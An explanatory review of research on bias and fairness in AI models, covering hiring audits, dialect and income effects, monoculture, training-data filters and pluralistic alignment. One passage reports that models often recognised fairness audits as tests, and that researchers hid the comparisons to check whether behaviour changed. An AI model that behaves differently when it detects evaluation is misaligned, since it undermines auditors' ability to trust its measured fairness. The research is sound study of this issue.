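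Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that is easiest to see. It's easy to notice that Lakisha got a lower score than Emily for the same application, but testing for dialect bias takes more thought because someone has to rewrite the application in another dialect. The results fit this explanation, though Törnberg didn't observe how any of the models were trained.

The size of the dialect gap is less certain than its direction. The experiment used only 15 introductions, plus 20 angry or frustrated messages for questions about tone. Törnberg produced the African-American versions by applying nine grammatical features wherever they fitted. Real speakers vary in how many they use, and many use few or none in a job application. Hofmann and colleagues found that sentences with more dialect features triggered stronger stereotypes, so an applicant who uses only a few might lose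 much less than 30 points.

The form of the questions also makes the gaps look dramatic. The models had to answer "yes" if something was at least 51% likely and "no" otherwise. A model that estimated one text was 52% likely to be professional and another 50% likely would answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second every time. The 77-point fall means that models changed their answer for most of the texts, but the likelihood they estimated may have fallen by much less.

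### Prejudice or informality?

Whether writing seems "professional" depends partly on whether its level of formality suits the occasion. A White Londoner who wrote "I ain't got no experience" in a job application would probably be rated less professional too. If models penalise anyone's informal writing, the 77-point gap is weak evidence of prejudice against Black people.

Törnberg replies that African-American English follows its own grammatical rules, so there is no linguistic reason to call it unprofessional. That is true, but "professional" describes what employers expect, and many expect standard English. Structural critics such as Blodgett and colleagues would answer that this expectation is itself the prejudice. Both points can be right, since a model that correctly predicts an employer's reaction also passes on any prejudice behind it.

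Formality can't explain all the results, because a casual sentence about someone's hobbies isn't evidence that they lack self-discipline or have been to prison. The gaps on personal qualities were smaller, about 15 points for self-discipline and 18 for intelligence. This suggests that formality explains much of the 77-point gap, but that something closer to prejudice remains.

Hofmann and colleagues tested whether the models were reacting to African-American English in particular or to non-standard English in general. On their scale of how strongly a text triggered old stereotypes about African Americans, African-American English scored 0.029, Appalachian English 0.015 and Indian English 0.006. Text with random spelling mistakes and missing words also scored lower than African-American English, even though it was much harder for the models to process. "Finna", which is typical of African-American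 English, scored about twice as high as "fixin to", a Southern phrase with the same meaning.

So the bias in those models wasn't simply against all non-standard English. But the comparisons covered only GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, which are tiny by current standards, and in RoBERTa, Indian English scored almost as high as African-American English. Repeating the comparisons on a current model, with informal standard English added, would show much more clearly how much of the bias is against a person's casual style and how much is against the group that style suggests.

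### Choosing between two people

Many decisions are competitive, and models may behave differently when they compare people. Rozado asked 20 models to choose between a man and a woman in 24 situations. Half involved something good, such as a promotion or a mortgage, and half something bad, such as a redundancy or an eviction. Each pair of documents appeared twice, with the sexes swapped, so neither sex had better documents overall.

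For good outcomes, the models chose the woman 56.4% of the time, or 54.1% without the gender field. For bad outcomes, they chose the man 51.3% of the time, close to even. The models didn't clearly prefer women in the two medical situations. The only bad outcome with a clear gap was a relationship dispute, where they blamed the man more often.

Bai and colleagues, whose models gave women the less prestigious role, set a different task from Rozado's. They asked who should do which of two jobs, and the model had little basis for choosing except stereotypes about weddings and management. Rozado asked which of two people deserved a single prize, which is closer to what a developer worried about discrimination would check. The two results need not conflict, because the same model could prefer a woman for promotion and still assign Julia to the weddings workshop.

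The order of the candidates mattered about as much as their sex. In the good-outcome tests, models chose the first candidate 57.2% of the time. Rozado advises repeating each comparison with the candidates in random order and averaging the results. Models wrote all the documents, so the gaps might differ with real documents, in which men and women may not describe themselves the same way.

### Does the model pick the better candidate?

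A useless model can pass an audit for equal treatment of groups, for example by choosing applicants at random. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, therefore tested whether models could recognise the better of two candidates, as well as whether they ignored race and sex.

No one can say for certain which of two real applicants would do a job better, so the researchers built pairs of résumés with a known answer. They had models write résumés with exactly the qualifications that real job advertisements required. To make unequal pairs, they removed one to three of those qualifications, or added one to three that the employer preferred but didn't require. In equal pairs, only the wording and the signs of race and sex differed. A good screener should choose the better candidate in an unequal pair and call an equal pair a tie.

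The table shows four of the nine models. The ranges cover two sets of résumés, one written by Claude and one by Gemini, and the last column is for software engineers.

| Model | Chose the better candidate, one qualification apart | Chose the better candidate, three apart | Called equal candidates a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |
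| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |

Llama 3.3 70B looks very fair in the last column, but it also called many unequal candidates a tie. Most models' mistakes were wrong ties, and only a small share came from choosing the weaker candidate. A wrong tie does less damage if a recruiter then reads both résumés than if the software has to reject someone anyway. The models scored an average of 9 points lower on real résumés from Reddit, so the figures in the table are probably optimistic.

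Race and sex mattered mainly when the candidates were equal. If a résumé mentioned something like an award from an association of Black professionals, the models wrongly picked White men over an equal candidate 14% of the time and members of the other groups 24% of the time on average. When the researchers did not allow ties, several models chose women and Black candidates more often, while GPT-5 was close to even.

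Castleman and colleagues' results suggest that the models used group membership as a tie-breaker, although the researchers worry that post-training has made it override qualifications. When one candidate was clearly stronger, the models' mistakes favoured each group about equally often. A tie-breaker can still decide who gets an interview if hundreds of applicants have similar records.

A more recent audit tested whether the form of answer requested affects how a model responds to changes in a résumé. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) gave four open-weight models 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India and asked for several kinds of answer, including a yes or no and a score out of 100. After they removed three required qualifications from the résumés, the average score from one model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, fell for all 14 jobs, but its yes-or-no decisions became less favourable for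 only two.

If a missing qualification hardly changes a model's yes-or-no answers, a name is unlikely to change them either, however biased the model is. Some of the small gaps in Gao and colleagues' audit may therefore be due as much to the kind of question asked as to low bias in the model.

Averages can also hide large differences between individuals. Roy and colleagues found no overall difference in scores between surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which have constitutional protection, and other surnames. Yet for one weakened résumé, GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78. Only Nadar was on the list of protected-group surnames. The researchers picked out such examples after seeing the results, and in some the protected-group surname scored higher. The gaps therefore look more like instability than caste prejudice, but an applicant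 could still lose 23 points because of her surname.

### Why audits disagree

Vohra and Ravikiran investigated how much of the disagreement comes from the audits themselves. They tested five models newer than most of those above, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The models judged job applications, loan applications and emergency patients. In each case, they gave ratings, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked people in groups of four. Only the names signalled race and sex.

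None of the researchers' 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a clear difference after correction for the number of comparisons. Job applications with Black names got ratings 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, about half the advantage reported in an earlier study of charitable aid.

Models often recognise that they are being tested, which could make such results misleading. When the four applications were identical except for names that signalled different races, the models usually described the request as a fairness test, and they always gave all four people the same rank. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. A tie was allowed, and it was the correct answer because the qualifications were identical, so the equal ranks don't show that the models changed their behaviour for a test.

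The researchers therefore also hid the comparison among applications of different quality. When they asked the models what these requests were for, only 2% of the answers mentioned fairness or bias. The results still showed no clear racial gap. Additional hiring tests ruled out an average penalty for Black names of more than about a twentieth of a place in the ranking. This is good evidence against a hidden bias about names in these five models, at least in hiring. The results for loans and emergency patients were too imprecise to exclude a penalty as large as the one found in the charitable-aid study.

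An application's position in the list had an effect of about a tenth of a place, at least as large as any measurable effect of race or sex. The direction of this effect depends on the model and the task. Vohra and Ravikiran, like Rozado, found an advantage for people near the top of the list. But all four models that Roy and colleagues tested chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and two chose it less than half the time when it came first.

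An auditor can also accidentally make a model look biased. In one side experiment, Vohra and Ravikiran's models seemed to rate Black names 0.32 points lower than White ones, but their schedule had attached Black names to weaker applications. When they compared the same applications under Black and White names, the gap was 0.01 points.

Bias also varies between models, so an employer can't assume that a result for one company's model holds for another's. Roy and colleagues compared names from five ethnic groups and found 29 statistically significant differences, all in Nemotron. Nemotron gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's.

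Neither study tested dialect, which had by far the largest effects in Törnberg's experiments. The evidence that recent models treat people fairly therefore mostly concerns how they respond to names.

Even for names, a fair score doesn't mean that the old associations are gone. Roy and colleagues also asked their four models to invent names for people in various jobs. At most 0.24% of the orthopaedic surgeons had women's names, but at least 91% of the obstetricians and gynaecologists did. Between 8% and 11% of the names had surnames from the Scheduled Castes and Tribes, who make up about 29% of India's population. Part of that gap may reflect who holds such jobs today. A hospital could use one of these models to score applicants without any overall penalty for caste, then ask it to invent employees for a training manual and get almost no female orthopaedic surgeons.

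## Do biased systems leave people with less power to choose?

To find out whether bias reduces people's power to choose, researchers have to study what people can do after a model gives its answer, as well as the answer itself. A low score does not harm an applicant if nobody acts on it. People can also lose out without ever being scored, since a chatbot can give them worse help than it gives others. Researchers also have to count the people who have gained options through AI, because a tool can serve one group worse than another and still leave both better off.

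### Worse answers for less fluent English

People who struggle to write in English have more reason than most to ask a chatbot for help with a letter. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested whether such users get worse help. They took writing requests sent to chatbots in Chinese and had a model translate each one into English at several levels of skill. The levels ran from 1 to 4 on each of five scales: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling. One request at the lowest level began "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate".

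The resulting dataset, FABLE, contains 190,911 versions of such requests. The researchers gave a sample of 5,000 to 34 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and had another model rate the answers from 1 to 5. The models rarely copied users' spelling mistakes, but in a test of three models, weak organisation and limited vocabulary in a request tended to reappear in the answer.

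Each extra level on a scale was associated with an answer 0.04 to 0.14 points better. This calculation left out organisation, which overlapped too much with the other scales. The effect is small, but a learner is usually weaker on several scales at once. If the effects add up, being one level lower on all four scales would go with an answer 0.26 to 0.46 points worse. By comparison, a model with ten times as many parameters scored about 0.21 points higher.

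A model imitating Chinese-speaking learners wrote these requests, and real learners may make different mistakes. The instructions for the lowest content level also asked for vague ideas, so some of the penalty may come from asking a vaguer question. Human checkers gave the translations an average of 4.13 out of 5 for keeping their meaning. In a separate comparison of requests with similar meanings, those with better grammar got slightly worse answers, so the general pattern is more reliable than the figure for any one scale.

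The study rated only the first answer. A user can ask for a better one, but this takes time and enough English to notice what is wrong.

People also get worse answers when they ask about things that few people have written about. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of earlier research, explains that pretraining gives common facts more influence than rare ones. It reports weaker performance in Amharic and Sepedi, on reasoning problems written in African-American English, and on holidays in sub-Saharan Africa compared with American ones. Models also tend to invent answers about local statutes and the rules of lower courts. A tenant facing eviction may therefore get a fluent but wrong answer, and she is less likely than most people to have a lawyer who could correct it.

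### When a simpler explanation lowers the ceiling

A chatbot can also give people different answers depending on who they appear to be. In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) asked four models to explain maths and science problems to students, each described in a sentence. They invented 100 student profiles for India and 100 for the United States. They compared the explanations using readability formulas, which convert word and sentence length into an American school grade.

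Income made a difference in every model. For example, GPT-4o-mini explained problems from an Indian entrance exam at grade 11.1 for Indian students from high-income families and 10.7 for those from low-income families. For American students the figures were 11.2 and 10.6. Most of the models also gave disabled students simpler explanations, though GPT-OSS-20B did the reverse in the Indian tests. Caste and race mostly made no clear difference on their own. The effects added up, and the gap between the most privileged and most marginalised profiles reached 2.55 grades.

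One of the problems was to find the phase angle in a circuit with a lamp and a capacitor. A high-income student from an IIT, one of India's most selective engineering colleges, got an explanation at grade 18.7 that went almost straight into the calculation. A disabled, low-income, rural student from a state college got one at grade 8.4, which began by explaining what a lamp and a capacitor do. Both explanations had the same length limit, but only the first reached the phase angle, because the second used up its space on the basics.

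A low reading grade level isn't bad in itself. Readability formulas don't distinguish simple writing from simple physics, and many students at an IIT would prefer shorter sentences. Gupta and colleagues didn't measure learning and make no claim about which level teaches best. But a simpler explanation helps only if it leads the student to the same understanding, and the student who asked for a phase angle and didn't get one could learn less from the answer.

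The model's reason for simplifying also matters. If a student says she is lost at the second step, a simpler explanation responds to a difficulty she has described. Her family's income is a much weaker sign of whether she understands capacitors, especially at an IIT, where everyone has passed the same difficult exam. Yet IIT students from marginalised castes with low or middle incomes got explanations about 0.9 grades simpler than their privileged classmates did. Having been taught in Hindi is a better reason to use plain English, but it doesn't justify leaving out physics.

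The student can't see other students' explanations, so she may not know she could ask for a harder one. Gupta and colleagues suggest that tools offer several levels and let students choose, but a student who has learned to expect little of herself may always pick the easiest. A tutor could instead begin with a question or two to find out what she knows.

It is uncertain how often this happens outside an experiment, because students don't usually tell a chatbot their income and caste, though it could infer some of this from earlier conversations. The four models are also from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

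### Who uses AI, and for what

People can also miss out on AI's benefits by using it less. *The AI Gap* (Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2025) surveyed 1,000 people in the United States and Britain, who placed themselves on a ten-step ladder of social position. Those on the bottom three steps used chatbots less often than those on the top three. They were also more likely to use chatbots for entertainment and general questions, and less likely to use them for work, writing or coding.

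The researchers also collected 6,482 requests that participants had sent to chatbots. Requests from people at the bottom of the ladder averaged 27 words, compared with 18 for people at the top. The lower group used slightly more concrete words and more often greeted or thanked the chatbot. Bassignana and colleagues worry that models may work better for one style than the other, but they didn't compare the chatbots' answers.

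Part of the gap probably reflects people's jobs, since a cleaner has less use for coding help than an analyst. The gap can still be harmful, because if AI raises pay mainly in office jobs, people who already earn more will gain more. The survey recruited participants online, so it missed people with little or no internet access, and the gap in the whole population may be larger.

### Following a biased recommendation

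Employers often answer worries about biased software by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. This protects applicants only if that person can resist a biased recommendation. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can do so, using 528 participants in the United States, most of whom had little or no hiring experience.

Participants read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian. All four were men and about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unsuitable, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him. In every remaining round, the participant had therefore picked two candidates from one group and one from the other.

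Each person did this four times, once without AI and three times with recommendations that the researchers had written to look like an AI system's. One set was neutral, one moderately biased and one severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on tests of three real models. The table shows the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner.

| Recommendations | Share favouring White candidates | Estimated chance that participants favoured White candidates |
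|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased towards the other group | 0% | 9% |

Without advice, participants favoured neither group. When the advice was moderately biased, they reproduced the bias almost exactly, whichever group it favoured. When the advice was severely biased, they followed it about 90% of the time. Results for low-status jobs were similar, at about 85%.

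The four candidates were equally good, however, so participants with four minutes to choose between them could reasonably follow any advice they got. The experiment doesn't show that people would pick a worse candidate on an AI's advice. But a recruiter with 300 applications will have many near-ties, and biased advice could decide most of them in favour of the same group.

Wilson and colleagues also looked for ways to reduce the effect. Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person links, say, White faces with high status. Workplace bias training often includes such tests. Participants who took the test first chose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job about 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons behind this figure was statistically significant. The test also didn't clearly reduce the influence of the recommendations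 on people's choices.

Distrusting the AI gave people limited protection from its bias. Participants who called the recommendations poor were still 45% less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when the advice was severely biased towards the other group than when they had no advice. Among those who said the advice wasn't important to them, choices barely changed when severe bias matched racial stereotypes, but changed a lot when it contradicted them. These results are exploratory and need further testing.

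### Recruiters who feel in control

Professional recruiters might be harder to sway than members of the public. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiters in the United States in late 2025 for *Resume-ing Control*. The recruiters overwhelmingly said that they made the decisions, with one saying, "I'm the deciding factor, right?"

Many recruiters had AI write the job description, interview questions and scoring guide, and summarise the interviews. One recruiter passed these summaries to the hiring manager and said people very rarely went back to the transcripts. Another said she could "almost blindly" advance the 15% of applicants an AI agent had approved, yet she still felt in control because she was responsible for what the agent did.

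The manager may well be responsible for the decision, but she can't correct a mistake she never sees. If the summary leaves out an applicant's best answer, the manager still chooses freely between two candidates, but one of them looks weaker than she really is. Wilson's participants could at least read every résumé themselves.

The recruiters didn't always choose to use AI, either. Management ordered some of them to use it, and others felt they needed it to cope with the number of applications that candidates had written with AI. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that all ten models tested favoured AI-assisted hiring over hiring by people alone, so an employer who asks a chatbot for advice will probably be encouraged to use AI.

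AI sometimes worked against a recruiter's own prejudice. One recruiter had been reluctant to hire a woman whom a colleague already knew, but changed her mind after ChatGPT shortlisted the woman and she did well in a take-home test. The interviews can't show how often AI improved or worsened decisions, because everyone in this small sample already used it and the researchers relied on what people remembered and chose to tell them.

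### The same mistake at every employer

An applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can usually apply to another. This works less well if the other employer uses the same software.

Suppose a qualified applicant applies to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects 20% of qualified people. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in 10 million. If they all use one system that gives her the same verdict every time, the chance is 20%. An auditor who checked the employers one at a time wouldn't notice the difference, because each has an error rate of 20% either way.

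Researchers call this reliance on one system algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out.

| How the ten employers screen | Qualified people whom all ten reject, per million |
|---|---|
| Each makes independent mistakes | 0.1 |
| Each decides separately, but all share a prejudice | 14 |
| Five share a system, five make independent mistakes | 64 |
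| Nine share a system, one makes independent mistakes | 40,000 |
| All ten share a system | 200,000 |

Human recruiters' mistakes aren't independent, because Lakisha meets the same prejudice at many firms. The second row accounts for this by giving half the applicants a 35% chance of wrongful rejection at each employer and the other half a 5% chance, which still averages 20%. Far more people are shut out than with independent mistakes, but still very few compared with the last row. Human bias is inconsistent, which makes it hard to correct but also means that an applicant rejected by one recruiter may be accepted by another.

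Bias in a shared hiring system determines which group is shut out more often. If the system wrongly rejects 15% of qualified people in group A and 25% in group B, every employer using it turns away those same people. If ten employers instead made independent decisions with the same bias, qualified people in group B would still need more applications on average than those in group A to find a job, but only about one in a million would be rejected by all ten.

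Real hiring is less extreme than the case in the last row. Employers look for different skills and set different cut-offs, and a chatbot may score the same person differently on another day. Using different models also helps if the models make different mistakes. Gupta and colleagues think this would do little for the students in their study, because all four models had similar biases. But three of those models came from OpenAI, which makes the similarity less surprising. In the Indian résumé audit, only one of four models scored ethnic groups differently.

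One correction to a shared system does help applicants everywhere. And if the system makes fewer mistakes than the methods it replaced, more applications will get the right answer. But the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that even employers can end up with worse hires overall after they all replace their old methods with the same, more accurate algorithm.

Employers could keep the system and still give rejected applicants a second chance. Suppose each employer has a person review a random 10% of the applications that the system rejects, and the reviewer recognises a qualified applicant 80% of the time. The share of qualified people whom all ten employers reject then falls from 20% to about 9%. The reviewer shouldn't see the system's decision first, because she may follow it.

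### Where AI adds options

In some jobs, AI has most helped the workers who started furthest behind. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents, many of them in the Philippines, whose employer gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. With it, the agents solved about 15% more problems an hour on average. The least experienced agents improved most, while the most experienced barely improved. The agents' English also became more fluent.

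The assistant had learned from the best agents' conversations, so it gave newcomers advice that would otherwise have taken them months to learn. This early system was introduced in 2020 and 2021, and today's models could help with far more kinds of work. But solving more problems an hour doesn't guarantee an agent higher pay or a better job.

Some disabled people benefit more directly. Since 2023, blind people have been able to photograph a letter or a food packet and have the app Be My Eyes describe it with AI, without waiting for a sighted volunteer. Automatic captions let deaf employees follow a meeting when nobody has booked an interpreter. Both tools make mistakes, and a misread medicine label could be dangerous, but without these tools people often have no help.

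Language learners may also gain overall despite the results from FABLE, which compared them with more fluent users and not with people who had no chatbot. Since the models rarely copied spelling mistakes, a learner probably gets a better letter than she would have written alone, even if a native speaker gets a better one. This is a clear gain if she is writing to her landlord, but if she is competing for a job, it helps her only if her letter improves more than other applicants' letters do.

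Using AI to polish a job application could count against the applicant. Some of the recruiters Surati and colleagues interviewed had grown suspicious of polished applications and relied instead on gut instinct and "vibe checks" to judge who would fit in. An applicant who used AI only to correct her grammar might look dishonest to them, and a recruiter's sense of who fits in can easily favour people like the recruiter.

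### Feeling capable and having more options

Many people who use AI every day say it has given them more control over their lives. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and July 2025. The participants kept video diaries, and researchers interviewed each of them for about two hours in their homes and offices.

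Most described being able to do more, from fixing a door to handling difficult emotions. A father in Singapore had known nothing about support services for his autistic son. After using a chatbot, he could question clinicians and judge whether they were worth their fees. A woman working in Singapore said that better emails and preparation for meetings had earned her higher pay and more respect from male colleagues.

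People with unstable lives, who had little money or few people to rely on, reported the largest gains. One American woman with several jobs had recently lost a parent and drifted away from her friends. She used a chatbot as her nutritionist, adviser and "big sister", and credited it with reversing her prediabetes and helping her leave her partner. People with secure lives tended to use AI for narrower tasks and reported smaller gains or none.

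This is encouraging because it suggests that AI can be most useful to people who have the least, but it may also mean that they depend on it most. Someone with a doctor and a close family can check a chatbot's advice with them, while someone who has neither may act on its mistakes. Participants who reported gains also seldom used AI less after it failed them. One kept using her chatbot even though it failed to produce a promised presentation for investors with ten hours left before the meeting.

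The study can't show how much AI really changed these people's lives, because it had no comparison group and its participants were enthusiastic enough to use a chatbot every day. Google also funded the study and employed several of the researchers. Beacock and colleagues distinguish perceived gains from material ones, and warn that some of the perceived gains may be illusory. Few participants felt more able to influence institutions such as government or the labour market.

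One can check some of these gains by asking what the person can now do. The father in Singapore has more power over his son's care if he can go to another clinician. If he can't, he understands the situation better but has the same options as before. A woman who feels more confident after a chatbot praises her business plan has gained something too, but the bank may still refuse her a loan.

People can also lose options without feeling less free. The student with the easy explanation may be happy with it, and an applicant rejected by ten employers may never learn that the same program made all ten decisions. Surveys of users would not detect either loss. For the same reason, a recruiter's belief that she is in control is weak evidence that she is.

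### Testing whether assistants support agency

Researchers can test the assistant's behaviour instead of relying on users' feelings. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) created *HumanAgencyBench*, which tests for six kinds of behaviour that they think support agency.

| Behaviour | What the test looks for |
|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | The assistant asks for crucial information that the user left out |
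| Avoid value manipulation | It respects an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, even if following it costs the user money |
| Correct misinformation | It points out a false statement without being asked |
| Defer important decisions | It leaves a major life decision to the user, even if she asks it to decide |
| Encourage learning | It guides a student who has asked not to be told the answer |
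| Maintain social boundaries | It declines to become, for example, the user's boyfriend or financial adviser |

Language models wrote the 3,000 test messages, and another model marked the answers. Each answer started with ten points and lost some for each fault. In one test, a student asked why a statistic fell as she added variables to her analysis, and wanted to work it out herself. An assistant that suggested an experiment and asked guiding questions kept all ten points, while one that simply explained the reason lost them all.

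The 25 models showed low to moderate support for human agency. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation, an important weakness that an overall score would hide. More capable models did not consistently do better.

The results depend on what the researchers count as support. An experienced user may prefer a good guess to a clarifying question, and a lonely person may think that a chatbot companion gives her more options. Sturgeon and colleagues accept this and ask people not to treat the benchmark as a ranking or an objective measure of agency. The benchmark also tests only single replies to invented users, so its scores may not reflect whether an assistant makes someone dependent on it over a year or helps her find a better job.

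The benchmark also gives each model one score for all users, so it can't show whether an assistant supports some groups better than others. Researchers could find out by adding the student profiles from Gupta's audit to the same test messages. An assistant that encouraged rich students to work out the answer but gave it to poor students would then get a different score for each group.

An assistant could score the same for different groups and still affect them differently. Suppose two women ask whether to leave their jobs after an injury, and the assistant tells both that the decision is theirs. One can ask her lawyer. The other has no lawyer and little money, so she needs the assistant to explain how each choice would affect her income and her right to compensation before she can really decide for herself.

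## Would it help to change who supplies the data and the preferences?

The students, job applicants and language learners whom models serve badly had little say in how those models were trained. Developers choose the text used to pretrain a model and the people whose ratings shape it afterwards. Engineers who want to fix this tend to look for more representative text and raters. Structural critics want a bigger change, in which the people affected control the data.

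### Whose text gets through

Most developers start with a crawl of the public web and discard most of it. In 2020, OpenAI reduced 45 terabytes of crawled pages to 570 gigabytes for GPT-3. Developers also choose how often to sample each source, so they may train a model on Wikipedia several times and on an ordinary web page once or never.

The simplest filter is a blocklist, such as the list of offensive words that kept pages out of C4, a widely used collection of web text. The list's original purpose was to stop a search engine from suggesting rude phrases. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version made without the list. The list had removed 42% of the pages that software classified as African-American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classified as White-aligned English. If 1%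 of a crawl were in African-American English and the rest in White-aligned English, these rates would cut the African-American English share to about 0.6%.

Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. Most of the removed pages that the researchers read were sexual or offensive. But 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither, including some about same-sex marriage.

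The 42% figure is less reliable than it looks, because the software often misclassifies pages. In *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers of African-American English checked pages from C4 that the same kind of software had labelled as African-American English, and found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Still, the blocklist reduced the frequency of every grammatical feature of the dialect that the researchers looked for.

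Deas and colleagues also measured how much of the dialect remains in 12 open collections. Four of their results show how widely the share varies.

| Collection | Pages classified as African-American English |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2, lightly filtered | 0.18% |
| C4 without its blocklist | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages | 0.0009% |

Newer filters usually score a page for "quality" instead of looking for bad words. In one common design, a classifier learns to tell a reference collection, such as Wikipedia, from ordinary web pages, and the developer drops pages that don't resemble the reference enough. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) reports tests in which quality filters removed between 11% and 45% of the text, while a list of slurs and several hate-speech classifiers each removed less than 1%.

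Whether writing resembles Wikipedia also depends on social class. In 2022 Suchin Gururangan and colleagues ran a filter like GPT-3's on American school newspapers. It gave higher ratings to papers from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas, and its ratings didn't match factual accuracy. Deas and colleagues tested 16 recent filters and found that 13 were more likely to discard African-American English than standard English.

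A filter built on English needn't carry its bias into other languages. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) found that filters derived from English ones worked as well as filters built for each language, and it found no added bias towards English.

The newest audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), is harder to interpret. It tested four filters and three "guardrails", models that block harmful requests or answers once a chatbot is in use. A list of sexual words flagged 77% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. All three guardrails also flagged sentences about transgender people more often than those about cisgender people, and sentences about women more often than those about men.

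But these percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, so they don't show how much of all writing about transgender people a developer would lose. Two students who read 500 of the sentences would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. That figure is probably too high for flagged text in general, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the filters disagreed.

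Nobody outside the leading companies knows whether their filters do the same. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40, and training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about.

Switching the filters off would bring back bad text along with good. The native speakers judged that about a quarter of the dialect texts left in C4 after filtering reinforced stereotypes, and that about half were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements. Deas and colleagues also cite a study in which African-American users preferred chatbots that answer in standard English. Such users need a model that understands their dialect but may not want the model to imitate it.

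### Data as a safety question

Some AI safety writers argue that choosing training data is part of their field. They say a model learns about the world from its data, so if the data demean or omit some groups, what it learns is wrong. A model that advises hospitals and governments will then repeat bad decisions in many places. They think post-training comes too late to repair this fully, so developers should prevent the problem by governing the data, with help from the groups the data describe.

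The dialect bias that survived post-training fits this argument. But careful data can't prevent every bias. The models in the hiring game gave the Tufa and the Weki unequal jobs, even though these groups were invented for the game.

A more practical reason to treat the two subjects together is that filtering data for safety can make it less fair. A developer who removes text about drugs or sex to make a model safer may also remove health advice for drug users or gay men. One filter in Stranisci's audit flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts. Neglecting the data can be dangerous too. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, recall that LAION-5B, a popular collection of images, went offline after reports that it contained thousands of pictures of child sexual abuse.

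### When raters disagree

Post-training raises a different problem, because raters can disagree without any of them being wrong. Suppose people ask a chatbot how to follow up on a job application. Answer A is to phone the employer, and answer B is to email. Of 100 raters, the 80 who can hear prefer A and the 20 who are deaf prefer B.

Developers usually train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, so that the scores predict the raters' choices:

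chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

To predict 80%, the gap between the scores must be ln 4, or about 1.39. Training then makes the chatbot favour high-scoring answers. In the standard method, set out by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*,

new odds of A over B = old odds × e^(β × gap) = old odds × 4^β

where β is how hard the training pushes. If the chatbot started with even odds, it gives answer A 80% of the time when β is 1, 94% when β is 2 and 99.9% when β is 5. Many developers also replace the ratings with the majority's verdict before they start, which erases any record that 20 people disagreed.

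A pooled score treats disagreement as noise around one right answer. It predicts that 80% of people prefer A, which is 20 points off for hearing raters and 80 points off for deaf ones. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved more generally, in *MaxMin-RLHF*, that a single reward must fit a group worse as its share of the ratings gets smaller and its preferences get more unusual.

*Pluralistic alignment* refers to attempts to make a model serve people who disagree. The table compares the options when users have the same mix of preferences as raters.

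| Method | Hearing users who get their preferred answer | Deaf users who get theirs | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled reward, pushed hard | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Answers in proportion to the ratings | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| Best result for the worst-off group | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Separate models, with every user's group known | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Separate models, with the group guessed correctly 90% of the time | 90% | 90% | 90% |

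Separate models look best, but the chatbot has to know which users are deaf. If it asks, some people won't want to say. If it guesses, it may do what the tutors did when they gave poorer students easier explanations. Answering in proportion to each group's size helps few deaf users and annoys many hearing ones, though it sounds fair.

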